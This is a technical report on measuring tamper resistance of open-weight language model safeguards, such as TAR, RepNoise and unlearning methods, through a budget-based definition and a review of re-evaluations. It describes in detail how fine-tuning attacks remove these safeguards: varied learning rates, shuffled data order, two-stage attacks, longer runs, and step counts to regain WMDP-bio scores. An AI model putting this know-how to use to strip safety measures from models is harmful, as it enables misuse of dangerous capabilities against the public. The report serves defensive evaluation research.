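# Tamper resistance measured by which harmful models an attacker can reach

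## Open-weight models, tampering and the usual test of resistance

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may have added safeguards, which are changes to the model or its training data intended to stop harmful use. Tampering means modifying a copy of the released model in a way that weakens a safeguard. A model is tamper-resistant to the extent that its safeguards survive attempts to do this. Researchers disagree on how to measure tamper resistance. They usually run an attack and measure how long the safeguard lasts. Under a stricter definition, a release is resistant only if an attacker cannot turn it into a harmful model by any method with the resources they have.

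A developer that releases a model's weights gives up controls it would have over a closed model. A closed model runs on the developer's own machines, so the developer can watch how people use it, filter requests and answers, and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not recall the copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A developer can ship a content filter with the weights, but the filter runs on the user's computer, and the user can switch it off. The remaining protection is in the weights themselves, and it has to withstand changes the developer will never see.

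Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. In the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) recalled that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, withstood adversarial prompts quite well, but a couple of steps of fine-tuning removed its safeguards, and someone had done this within about a week of the release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing resistance, distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model to a harmless task and weakens its refusals in the process.

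### Weights, fine-tuning and the learning rate

The weights, or parameters, of a language model are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Listed in order, they form a vector, usually called $\theta$. Llama-3-8B, a common subject of these experiments, has about eight billion weights, so one can picture the released model as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and tampering as moving the point.

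Fine-tuning moves it in many small steps. The trainer needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some set of examples. For language models this is normally the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a model that spread its bets evenly over all of them would have a loss of $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, and one that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. At each step the trainer takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

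$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Optimizers such as AdamW first rescale each entry of the gradient, then multiply the result by the learning rate. If the learning rate is too small, the model barely changes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that many language models fail to learn at all below about $10^{-6}$. If it is too large, the updates overshoot and the model starts producing nonsense, which practitioners call divergence. The trainer can update every weight or, to save memory, train only a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged (parameter-efficient fine-tuning).

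### Kinds of safeguard

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves in place whatever knowledge it would need to fulfil them. Unlearning trains a finished model further to try to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject and keep the rest. Data filtering removes texts on the subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In training meant to resist fine-tuning, the developer simulates attacks and adjusts the weights until the simulated attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main example, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Developers can combine these methods.

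### How the usual test works

The evaluator picks a harmful dataset, such as scientific papers on the subject the model is supposed to lack knowledge of, and a recipe. A recipe is a fully specified attack procedure with fixed data, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. The evaluator then fine-tunes the released model with the recipe and scores the result on a benchmark.

Papers report the results of these attacks in two ways. Tamirisa and colleagues fix the length of the attack and report the final score. Rosati and colleagues instead set a threshold score of 60% on a test of biology knowledge and report how many steps the attack took to pass it, stopping after 510 steps if it had not. That count is the recovery time, the number of training updates a given recipe needs to turn the released model into a harmful one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in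 Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a formal version, the "loss hitting time", which counts the updates until the attacker's loss on a target dataset falls to a set level.

Recovery time depends on both the model and the attack recipe. For example, Rosati and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3.1-8B defended with TAR, which started at 29% on the biology test. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its score passed 60% after 66 steps on average, but with a learning rate ten times smaller, it was at 31% after 510 steps. An evaluator who had tried only the smaller learning rate would have reported a strong defense.

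The step is also an imprecise measure of an attacker's effort, because one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues tabulated ten earlier papers that had fine-tuned language models to bring out dual-use biology knowledge, and found maximum lengths from 8 steps to 3,000. But the 3,000-step attack used one example per step, whereas the 500-step attacks in the TAR paper used up to 128, and so processed up to about twenty times as many examples. The loss hitting time also excludes any preprocessing of the weights, so a claim about total compute has to add that separately. Casper and colleagues remark that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

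An attack can wreck a model while removing its safeguard, so a high harmfulness score alone doesn't show that the attack succeeded. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In their main experiments, they discard any attack that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. When they dropped this condition, some models scored as very harmful but had lost the competence that would make their compliance useful. General ability also matters when judging a defense. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would give excellent resistance but leave a model nobody would want. A fair test therefore also measures how much the safeguard reduces general ability before any attack.

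### WMDP-bio

Many of these experiments use WMDP-bio as their biology test. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built for more than $200,000. Experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 of them, including 1,520 on biology. Later papers use smaller versions. Tamirisa and colleagues give 3,668 questions for the whole set, and *Deep Ignorance* uses 1,273 biology questions. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70.5% on the biology part. The useful range for a model of that size is therefore about 25% to 70%, and the 60% threshold is near the top.

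The questions are a proxy because publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself spread that knowledge. They instead cover precursors, neighboring topics and components. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. To check the proxy, they tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more hazardous material, but a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory.

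A more practical weakness is that a model can do well on the test without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and each got at least half right. On 405 questions, nearly a third of the set, all three chose the correct answer. *Deep Ignorance* therefore reports results on the remaining 868, and on a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the ordinary version, a rise from 25% to the mid-forties under fine-tuning could mean that the model has recovered knowledge of virology, or just that it has learned how people write multiple-choice tests. A rise to 65% is harder to explain by test-taking skill alone.

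### A budget in the threat model, a sample in the test

A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. The one in the TAR paper is a useful historical example because it is explicit and the paper's test was unusually broad for 2024. Tamirisa and colleagues suppose that a defender releases weights $\theta_G$ carrying a safeguard $G$. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights and wants a modified model that does as badly as possible on a safety metric, which for biology is the error rate on WMDP-bio. The attacker's only constraint is to stay within "reasonable compute limits", such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude anyone who would spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, reasoning that such an attacker could train a model without safeguards in the first place.

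That exclusion is sensible, but it leaves a wide gap between the illustration and the limit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with 305 million, in runs of about 17 hours on two GPUs. This was more fine-tuning than in any of the earlier work they compared, yet it used only roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. An attacker willing to do one percent as much training as the original could run the attack eighteen times, and it would be odd to call one percent a significant fraction. The threat model also doesn't limit the attacker's data or know-how.

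The threat model describes the attacker by a budget, but the paper defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the safety metric stays high across "a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". The biosecurity experiments used 26 attack recipes, all of them supervised fine-tuning for 500 steps. The recipes varied the dataset, the optimizer, the learning rate (three values, spanning a factor of twenty), the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the choice between full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. These options combine into 864 different recipes, most of which nobody ran. They also leave out pruning, merging with other models, distillation and the other ways of changing a model that Casper and colleagues list as largely unstudied against these defenses.

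The TAR team ran 26 attacks rather than 864, which was still more than most earlier work had run. But their own account shows how much the results can depend on which attacks are tested. Early versions of the method failed against a two-stage attack that used harmless data in one stage and harmful data in the other. After the team added a short version of this attack to the simulated attacks in training, WMDP-bio accuracy following the two-stage attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The threat model was the same before and after. If nobody had thought of the two-stage attack, the weaker safeguard might have been released with a better evaluation than it deserved.

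Some parts of an attack recipe, such as the order of the data, are easy to overlook as choices. Tamirisa and colleagues later discovered that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks presented the data only in orders already used to train the defense. With new orders, the safeguard still held for 500 steps in nearly all attacks, but at 1,000 steps the outcome varied with the order.

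Averaging adds a further difficulty, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. An average of 35.2% over 26 attacks could mean that 25 of them left the model at 33.8% and the last restored it completely, to 70.5%. The TAR paper plots its attacks one by one and reports weaker resistance against parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues go further and report the worst case. For each pair of attack and model, they search over 40 settings and keep the most harmful result that respects the limit on lost ability. This is a better sample of the possible attacks, but it still doesn't cover all of them.

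The gap is easy to state in symbols. Write $A$ for an attack, $c(A)$ for its cost, $B$ for the attacker's budget and $S$ for the safety metric. To be safe against the attacker in the threat model, a release needs

$$\min_{A:\; c(A)\le B} S\big(A(\theta_G)\big)$$

to be high, where the minimum runs over every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. The test computes $S$ for a finite list $A_1,\dots,A_{26}$. If any attack on the list succeeds, the safeguard has failed. If all of them fail, the lowest score among them is only an upper bound on the minimum that matters, and the test gives no indication of how far below it the true value lies.

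## Resistance defined by which harmful models are within budget

One response to this gap is to define resistance by the minimum over all attacks within the attacker's budget, and to treat attack runs as one way of estimating that minimum. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to release decisions. It advises developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and to consider the full range of modified versions that might follow a release.

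To turn this advice into a definition, this report combines a harm threshold, a condition on general ability and the idea of minimizing over attacks, all of which have precedents in the papers named below. To connect them, it adds the three-part budget, the union over every algorithm and the frontier.

### The harmful set

Write $h(m)$ for a model's score on a harmful task and $g(m)$ for its score on a test of general ability. The harmful set contains every model that does well enough on both:

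$$H=\{\,m:\; h(m)\ge\phi,\;\; g(m)\ge\gamma\,\}$$

Here $m$ can have any architecture, because someone who has the weights can add layers or change how the model runs. With thresholds that researchers already use, $H$ could contain every model that scores at least 60% on WMDP-bio and has lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro.

The threshold $\phi$ comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which lets the defender choose its value. One option is the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A laxer option requires only that a successful attack leave the defended model less harmful than an undefended one. The paper accepts this as an early research goal but not as an actual defense.

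The choice of harmful task matters as much as the threshold. Casper and colleagues point out that a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them if its prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. If the task allows such documents, a release may belong to $H$ before any tampering, in which case its resistance to fine-tuning doesn't matter. But forbidding them excludes from $H$ some models that a real attacker would find useful.

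### The attacker's budget

The budget is a triple $B=(C,D,I)$ of compute, data and information. Tamirisa and colleagues limit only compute, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker already has enough harmful data. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, give a good reason for separating compute from data. A pretrained model helps an attacker who has few examples mainly because it can learn from them. If examples are plentiful, even a randomly initialized model may eventually learn the task, and pretraining mainly saves computation. A safeguard could therefore increase the compute an attacker needs without increasing the data, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data is in practice.

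Information covers whatever else the attacker knows or holds, such as code, keys or an understanding of how the safeguard works. The definition fails if it leaves information out. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, described the same problem for hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a string of fixed length. Cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. But there are more inputs than outputs, so collisions exist, and so does a short program that has one written into it and prints it immediately. That program exists even if nobody knows how to write it, so "no efficient algorithm finds a collision" is false of every fixed hash function.

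For any release, there is a program that contains the weights of a harmful model and copies them to disk. It needs no data and hardly any compute. If the budget limited only data and compute, this program would be within budget and every release would have zero resistance.

One remedy is to count the program's length against the attacker's budget. For a model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, that would be about 16 gigabytes. Another is to count only algorithms that the attacker knows or could find with the rest of the budget. The second is closer to what people mean by an attacker's know-how, but it's much harder to make precise. Rogaway avoids defining what an attacker knows by stating theorems that include an explicit procedure for turning an attack on a larger system into a collision, so anyone who actually had the attack could also produce the collision.

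Which harmful models are within an attacker's budget also depends on what other attackers publish. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single compute node, professional teams that can do full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors with proprietary data and about as much compute as a model developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download and run. When a model is released publicly, the budget that matters is therefore often that of the best-resourced attacker willing to share a modified version.

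### The reachable set and its frontier

Write $A(\theta)$ for the model that algorithm $A$ produces from released weights $\theta$, and $c(A)$ for the compute, data and information it uses. The reachable set is

$$R(\theta,B)=\bigcup_{A:\;c(A)\le B}\{A(\theta)\}$$

where the inequality has to hold for each of the three resources. If $A$ involves chance, one also has to fix how likely success must be. The release is resistant at budget $B$ if $R(\theta,B)$ and $H$ have no model in common.

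The attacker's budget must cover the search for a good attack. Someone who tries fifty recipes and keeps the best result has run one algorithm that uses as much of the budget as all fifty runs. Similarly, the definition in *Self-Destructing Models* has the attacker pick the best procedure from a set, which is larger for an attacker with a larger budget.

Reachability has an older and narrower use in machine learning. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) introduced the term to study how easily a model trained for one task can learn another, and *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) notes that two tasks can be close by most measures even when training doesn't lead from one to the other. This older sense covers only training, but an attacker may change the weights in other ways, so a model can be out of reach in that sense and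 still belong to $R(\theta,B)$.

No release is resistant at every budget. Casper and colleagues argue that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defense can at best make this sufficiently onerous. A measure of resistance should therefore identify the budgets at which it ends. Let the frontier $F(\theta)$ be the set of smallest budgets at which the reachable set contains a harmful model. A budget is smallest if lowering any one of its three amounts would leave the attacker without a harmful model.

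As an invented example, suppose the same code defeats a release using either 1,000 GPU-hours and 100 examples or 10 GPU-hours and 100,000 examples, and neither attack works with less of either resource. Both budgets are on the frontier. Which one is easier to meet depends on whether the attacker is short of computers or of data.

Reducing the frontier to one number can hide the fact that the ranking of two schemes depends on how the attacker's resources are weighted. Cryptographers usually use one number, counting an attack that takes $2^n$ operations as $n$ bits of security. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, compare ML-KEM-768, a standardized encryption scheme, with the older cipher AES-192. If only the attacker's time counts, ML-KEM-768 has 186 bits and AES-192 has 192. If memory counts as much as time, the figures are 318 and 192. The ranking flips once the weight on memory passes about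 4.5% of the weight on time. They prove that when two schemes cross like this, no single rating can reflect the required resources faithfully, rank every pair and stay independent of the weights.

They acknowledge that the underlying mathematics is old and that their contribution is to show the crossing in real schemes. Whether the frontiers of real safeguards cross has to be tested, but it would not be surprising if they did. One safeguard might make an attacker collect far more data, while another mostly requires more computing time. A frontier would preserve that difference, and anyone with estimates of the prices could still use it to calculate the cheapest attack.

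### From one failed recipe to every affordable algorithm

Earlier definitions partly capture this kind of resistance. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes weak resistance, where training takes at least a certain number of steps to pass the harm threshold, from strong resistance, where no amount of training passes it. Strong resistance covers only supervised fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (2024) defines the defender's goal as maximizing the minimum number of training steps that a successful attack needs. This introduces a minimum, but still measures it in steps.

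The closest formal relative is Definition 2.1 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Let $\mathfrak{A}$ be a family of attacks and $\tau(\theta;A)$ the recovery time under attack $A$. Let $s(\theta)$ be some statistic of the release. A certificate is then a function $b$ such that

$$b(s(\theta))\;\le\;\inf_{A\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau(\theta;A)$$

for every release and attack dataset in a stated class. The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which here is the recovery time of the fastest attack. If $\mathfrak{A}$ contains a single attack, the certificate is attack-relative. If it contains more, the certificate is robust and has to hold for all of them.

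A robust certificate can still be narrow, because whoever states it chooses the family of algorithms it covers. That family could include only gradient descent at several learning rates. The certificate also counts only updates, and it need not include a condition on general ability. It becomes the budget definition if $\mathfrak{A}$ contains every algorithm, the full cost $c(A)$ replaces the number of updates, and success means producing a model in $H$.

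Under the budget definition, a defender has to allow for attacks designed around its particular safeguard, even if nobody has tried them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* already recommends trying such attacks, for instance by using Newton's method (which takes account of curvature as well as slope) against a defense whose guarantee assumes gradient methods. The budget definition is a demanding standard for defenses that work by slowing training down, since Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of them using compute that grows only linearly with model size. The defender also can't settle the length of the attack in advance, because the attacker chooses the training budget after release, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out.

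### A model with two weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* contains an example small enough to work out by hand. The model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes $f(x)=abx$, where $x$ is either $-1$ or $+1$. The attacker wants $f(x)=x$. Any pair with $ab=1$ achieves this, so the harmful set is a hyperbola with one branch through $(1,1)$ and another through $(-1,-1)$. Because $x^2=1$, the squared loss and its gradient are

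$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2,\qquad \nabla L=\big((ab-1)\,b,\;(ab-1)\,a\big)$$

A release at $(0,1)$ and one at $(0,0)$ both output zero for every $x$, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. At $(0,1)$ the gradient is $(-1,0)$, and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. At $(0,0)$ both entries of the gradient are zero, so gradient descent stays there at any learning rate. Against this attack, the recovery time is one step for the first release and infinite for the second.

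An attacker could nonetheless succeed by setting each weight to 1. This requires knowing the solution in advance, which would be a large advantage in a model with eight billion weights, but the attacker can also succeed without it. Changing $b$ from 0 to 1 leaves every output at zero and requires no knowledge of the harmful task, and gradient descent then succeeds in one step. Adding 0.01 to both weights also works. Gradient descent with step size 1 then roughly doubles both weights at each early step, and the loss is below 0.001 after seven steps.

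Measuring distance gives a third result. The harmful points nearest to $(0,0)$ are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ away. For $(0,1)$, the squared distance $a^2+(1/a-1)^2$ is smallest where $a^4+a-1=0$, which puts the nearest harmful point at roughly $(0.72,\,1.38)$, about 0.82 away. (The paper gives the behavior under gradient descent; the distances are a separate calculation.) So $(0,0)$ is 1.7 times as far from harm as $(0,1)$ by distance and infinitely harder to attack by recovery time, but the easiest attack on either takes almost no effort.

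A model with two weights can't show how common such dead spots are in language models, where random batches would often move the weights out of one. But a single counterexample is enough to show that a long recovery time doesn't rule out a low-budget attack.

### The cost of doing without the release

The union includes algorithms that do not use $\theta$, since an attacker can ignore the released weights and train a model from scratch or get one from another source. Let $F_\varnothing$ be the frontier of an attacker without access to the release. Any budget that suffices without the release also suffices with it, so no safeguard can raise $F(\theta)$ above $F_\varnothing$.

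Henderson and colleagues built their definition around this comparison. They want a model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". For an attacker with $n$ examples $D_n$, they measure the advantage that the release confers as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal F}M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big)$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task, $\mathcal F$ is the set of procedures the attacker can search and $\theta_r$ is a set of random weights. A second formula compares the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ideally the advantage is zero or less. If $\mathcal F$ includes the option of replacing the weights with $\theta_r$, it can't be less than zero, because an attacker who finds the released weights a hindrance will discard them.

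Their experiment shows how little protection even the best possible safeguard can give. They tried to stop a very small language model from identifying gender in professional biographies while it could still identify the profession. With 50 fine-tuning trials per simulated attacker, the defended model did about as well on gender as one with random weights, which is the best possible result. But on the original biographies, a model with random weights reached over 90% accuracy from 10 examples. They had to replace the pronouns with "they" before the pretrained model had much of an advantage for a safeguard to remove.

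*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) sets a seemingly higher standard, counting a model as immunized only if fitting a linear predictor for the harmful task is harder on the model's features than on the raw input. An attacker who has the raw input can fit the predictor to it directly, so making the features any harder to use than the raw input adds no further protection.

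Random weights may also be too generous a baseline. Henderson and colleagues note that malicious actors can turn to another open model if an equally capable one exists. If a comparable model without safeguards is free to download, a safeguard that costs millions of dollars to remove adds little protection. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch or distill the model (train a new one to imitate it). That keeps their analysis manageable, but the ceiling has to be the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative, including these.

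Conversely, a release that takes few resources to attack may add little danger if the same capability takes few resources to get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing this marginal risk before release. They also recognize that this comparison can miss small increases in risk that add up across successive releases. Each release adds to what is available elsewhere and can lower the ceiling for the next, so every release in a series could look harmless compared with the one before.

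Research on watermarks met the same limit. A watermark here is a hidden change to a model's weights that makes its text identifiable. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, call a watermark unremovable if every attacker with a feasible running time has only a negligible chance of producing an unwatermarked model of acceptable quality. Like the definition above, this one has a target set, a quality condition and a claim about all efficient algorithms. But an attacker who knows enough to train a good model can ignore the watermarked one. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker's uncertainty about the original weights follows a normal distribution centered on the released ones. Its proof for watermarks in text also assumes that the attacker changes only certain weights in the last layer. The paper could cover every efficient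 algorithm because it limited what the attacker knows, which is a further reason to include information in the budget.

### Five requirements for a measure

Nobody can compute a language model's frontier by checking every algorithm, so people need a measure that they can obtain from a release and that indicates where the frontier lies. A good measure would meet five requirements.

1. It covers the whole harmful set. The cost of restoring one particular harmful model, such as the version that existed before unlearning, overstates resistance if others are easier to reach. In the two-weight example, $(1,1)$ is at distance 1 from the release at $(0,1)$, but the nearest harmful point is at 0.82.
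2. It bounds the cost of every affordable attack from below, including attacks that nobody has tried.
3. It gives the same value to sets of weights that an attacker can cheaply exchange for one another without changing the model's outputs. Otherwise the attacker can switch to the most vulnerable version first, which is why a certificate that ignores such changes can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest version.
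4. People can estimate it for models with billions of weights, at a cost that a developer would accept before a release.
5. They can compare it with the cost of obtaining a harmful model without the release, in the same units.

The second and fourth requirements are hard to meet together. Running attacks is feasible but gives only upper bounds on the resources an attacker needs, and lower bounds that hold for all algorithms are rare even in fields where researchers have sought them for much longer. Gupta and Rana remark that for essentially all deployed cryptographic schemes, including AES, the best provable lower bound is a very small fraction of the claimed security. People trust AES mainly because experts have attacked it in public for more than two decades without breaking it. Safeguards for open-weight models have had only a few years of such scrutiny, and many have failed.

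## The case for measuring resistance by running attacks

If someone attacks a release with 10 GPU-hours and 1,000 examples and ends up with a model in the harmful set, then the release is not resistant at that budget. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of how the safeguard works, and later discoveries can only lower the upper bound on the budget an attacker needs. Because the result is measured in hours, examples and dollars, a developer can compare it with what it would take to get a harmful model elsewhere.

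Running attacks also lets evaluators compare defenses that work in completely different ways. One defense may scramble a model's internal activations and another may train against simulated attackers, but an evaluator can fine-tune both on the same data for the same number of steps and see which fails first. Any other measure has to be checked against attacks anyway, since a measure that rated a release as safe after somebody had broken it with little effort would be wrong.

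Running attacks doesn't establish a lower bound on the resources an attacker needs, but supporters of this method can reply that people trust AES on the same kind of evidence. The strength of that reply depends on how well defenses that passed their first tests have performed in later tests.

### Two defenses tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR again, along with RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. They attacked the models that the defenses' developers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the original papers considered.

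The original RepNoise test always presented the data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates in the original results, the most harmful of the five models scored almost the same as an undefended one. They also repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third partly restored the model's score on WMDP-bio, to about 45%. For each of the three, the best of five repeats scored above 60%. The original figures lay within the range of the repeats, so they were accurate, but each came from a single run of an attack whose results vary widely.

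An appendix to *Representation Noising* had already described this sensitivity. At a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, the defense held for three passes through the data with one random seed and failed within the first pass with another. The sensitivity matters less to an attacker than to an evaluator. An attack that works one time in five takes five tries on average, which multiplies the compute by five but requires no more data or know-how.

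Other small changes had similar effects. Qi and colleagues replaced each paper's own training code with a widely used library and kept the main settings the same. The attacks then succeeded more consistently, and the model defended with RepNoise resisted them no better than the undefended model. Changing only the learning-rate schedule made one unreliable attack on TAR reliable. Qi and colleagues also recovered much of the biology score without using the hazardous texts, by training on texts that TAR was supposed to let the model keep handling.

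Even before any attack, the score depended on how evaluators asked the questions. The first public TAR model scored near 25% with the benchmark's official prompt. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers, it scored above 45%. A model could score about the same by always choosing the longest option, so this doesn't prove that the TAR model still knew the biology, but the official prompt clearly understated the score the model could reach. The TAR team's second version fixed this problem, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense and scored 4.8% on a test of grade-school mathematics, where the undefended model scored 74.4%.

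These results cover only two defenses, and Qi and colleagues say that later versions might do better. But none of the changes required much ingenuity, and an attacker could make most of them by accident.

### Continuing the same attack

An attacker also decides when to stop. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each accounts for only a limited attack, such as one that changes the weights by a bounded amount or a short simulated one. They then tested six of the defenses on four models of seven or eight billion weights. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers, which took 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

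At 21 checkpoints in each run, they measured general capability with 600 questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they are. All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the run than at release, by 0.372 on average. This is weaker evidence against the defenses than it sounds, because the smallest rise was 0.022, which hardly counts as a successful attack. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

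In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended runs. Many of these defenses therefore caused little delay, and the attacker didn't need the extra passes.

One exception was a defense called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr-7B, at or below 0.069 throughout, though the defended model began with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defense. Another was CTRAP. Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, but its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That loss of nearly 13% would disqualify the attack under a 10% limit on capability loss.

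*A Few Steps Further* also acknowledges that three passes are a finite budget, so VAA might fail on Zephyr after more passes. The study used a single seed per run and repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones. It borrows a useful check from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which is to plot the attack's success against its length and confirm that doubling the length adds nothing. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, also tracks models throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the results as a "tamper resistance integral". The full curve is still worth publishing, because an attacker can stop at whichever checkpoint is most useful.

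### One defense at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defenses at five learning rates, with three seeds for each combination. They stopped a run when the model reached 60% on WMDP-bio, when it diverged, or after 510 steps. The table gives their results for nine of the defenses, most of them unlearning methods, and for undefended Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the lowest average across the five learning rates.

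| Defense | Score before attack | Steps to 60% at $10^{-6}$ | Steps to 60% at $10^{-5}$ | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached (46.8%) | 30 | 30 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | not reached (49.9%) | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached (50.6%) | 40 | 40 |
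| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | not reached (45.6%) | 43 | 43 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | not reached (44.4%) | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached (30.7%) | 66 | 66 |
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |

All nine defenses fail within about 70 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-6}$, seven of them appear to work, and TAR appears to work extremely well. But $10^{-6}$ is close to the lowest rate at which many language models learn at all, so much of the apparent resistance comes from the attacker's low learning rate. Even the undefended model took 93 steps at that rate, compared with 10 at the highest rate.

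Ranking methods by a single column can also give the wrong order. At $10^{-6}$, RMU resists the attack and ELM does not, but at $3\times10^{-5}$ RMU lasts 23 steps and ELM lasts 20. At $5\times10^{-6}$, GradDiff seems to outlast TAR by 223 steps to 126, but at $3\times10^{-5}$ it lasts only 50 steps to TAR's 66. The 223 is also unreliable. Rosati and colleagues report it as 223 ± 248 over three seeds, which is consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that ran to the limit. An attacker with a few tries would get one of the short runs.

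The last column is the best guide to how much effort an attack takes. TAR lasted more than three times as long as ELM and over six times as long as no defense, and the data-filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted longer still, at 126 steps. But the models started from different scores. The undefended one started at 48.2% and had less far to climb, which exaggerates the benefit of every defense in the table. The attacks also used only five learning rates, so an attacker might find another that works faster.

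### Searching for the worst case

The obvious response to these failures is to search harder for attacks that work before calling a defense successful. Hossain and colleagues did this with TamperBench, testing 21 open models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of attack. These include fine-tuning on harmful examples in English or French, fine-tuning on harmless text, and an attack on the model's internal representations that doesn't change its weights.

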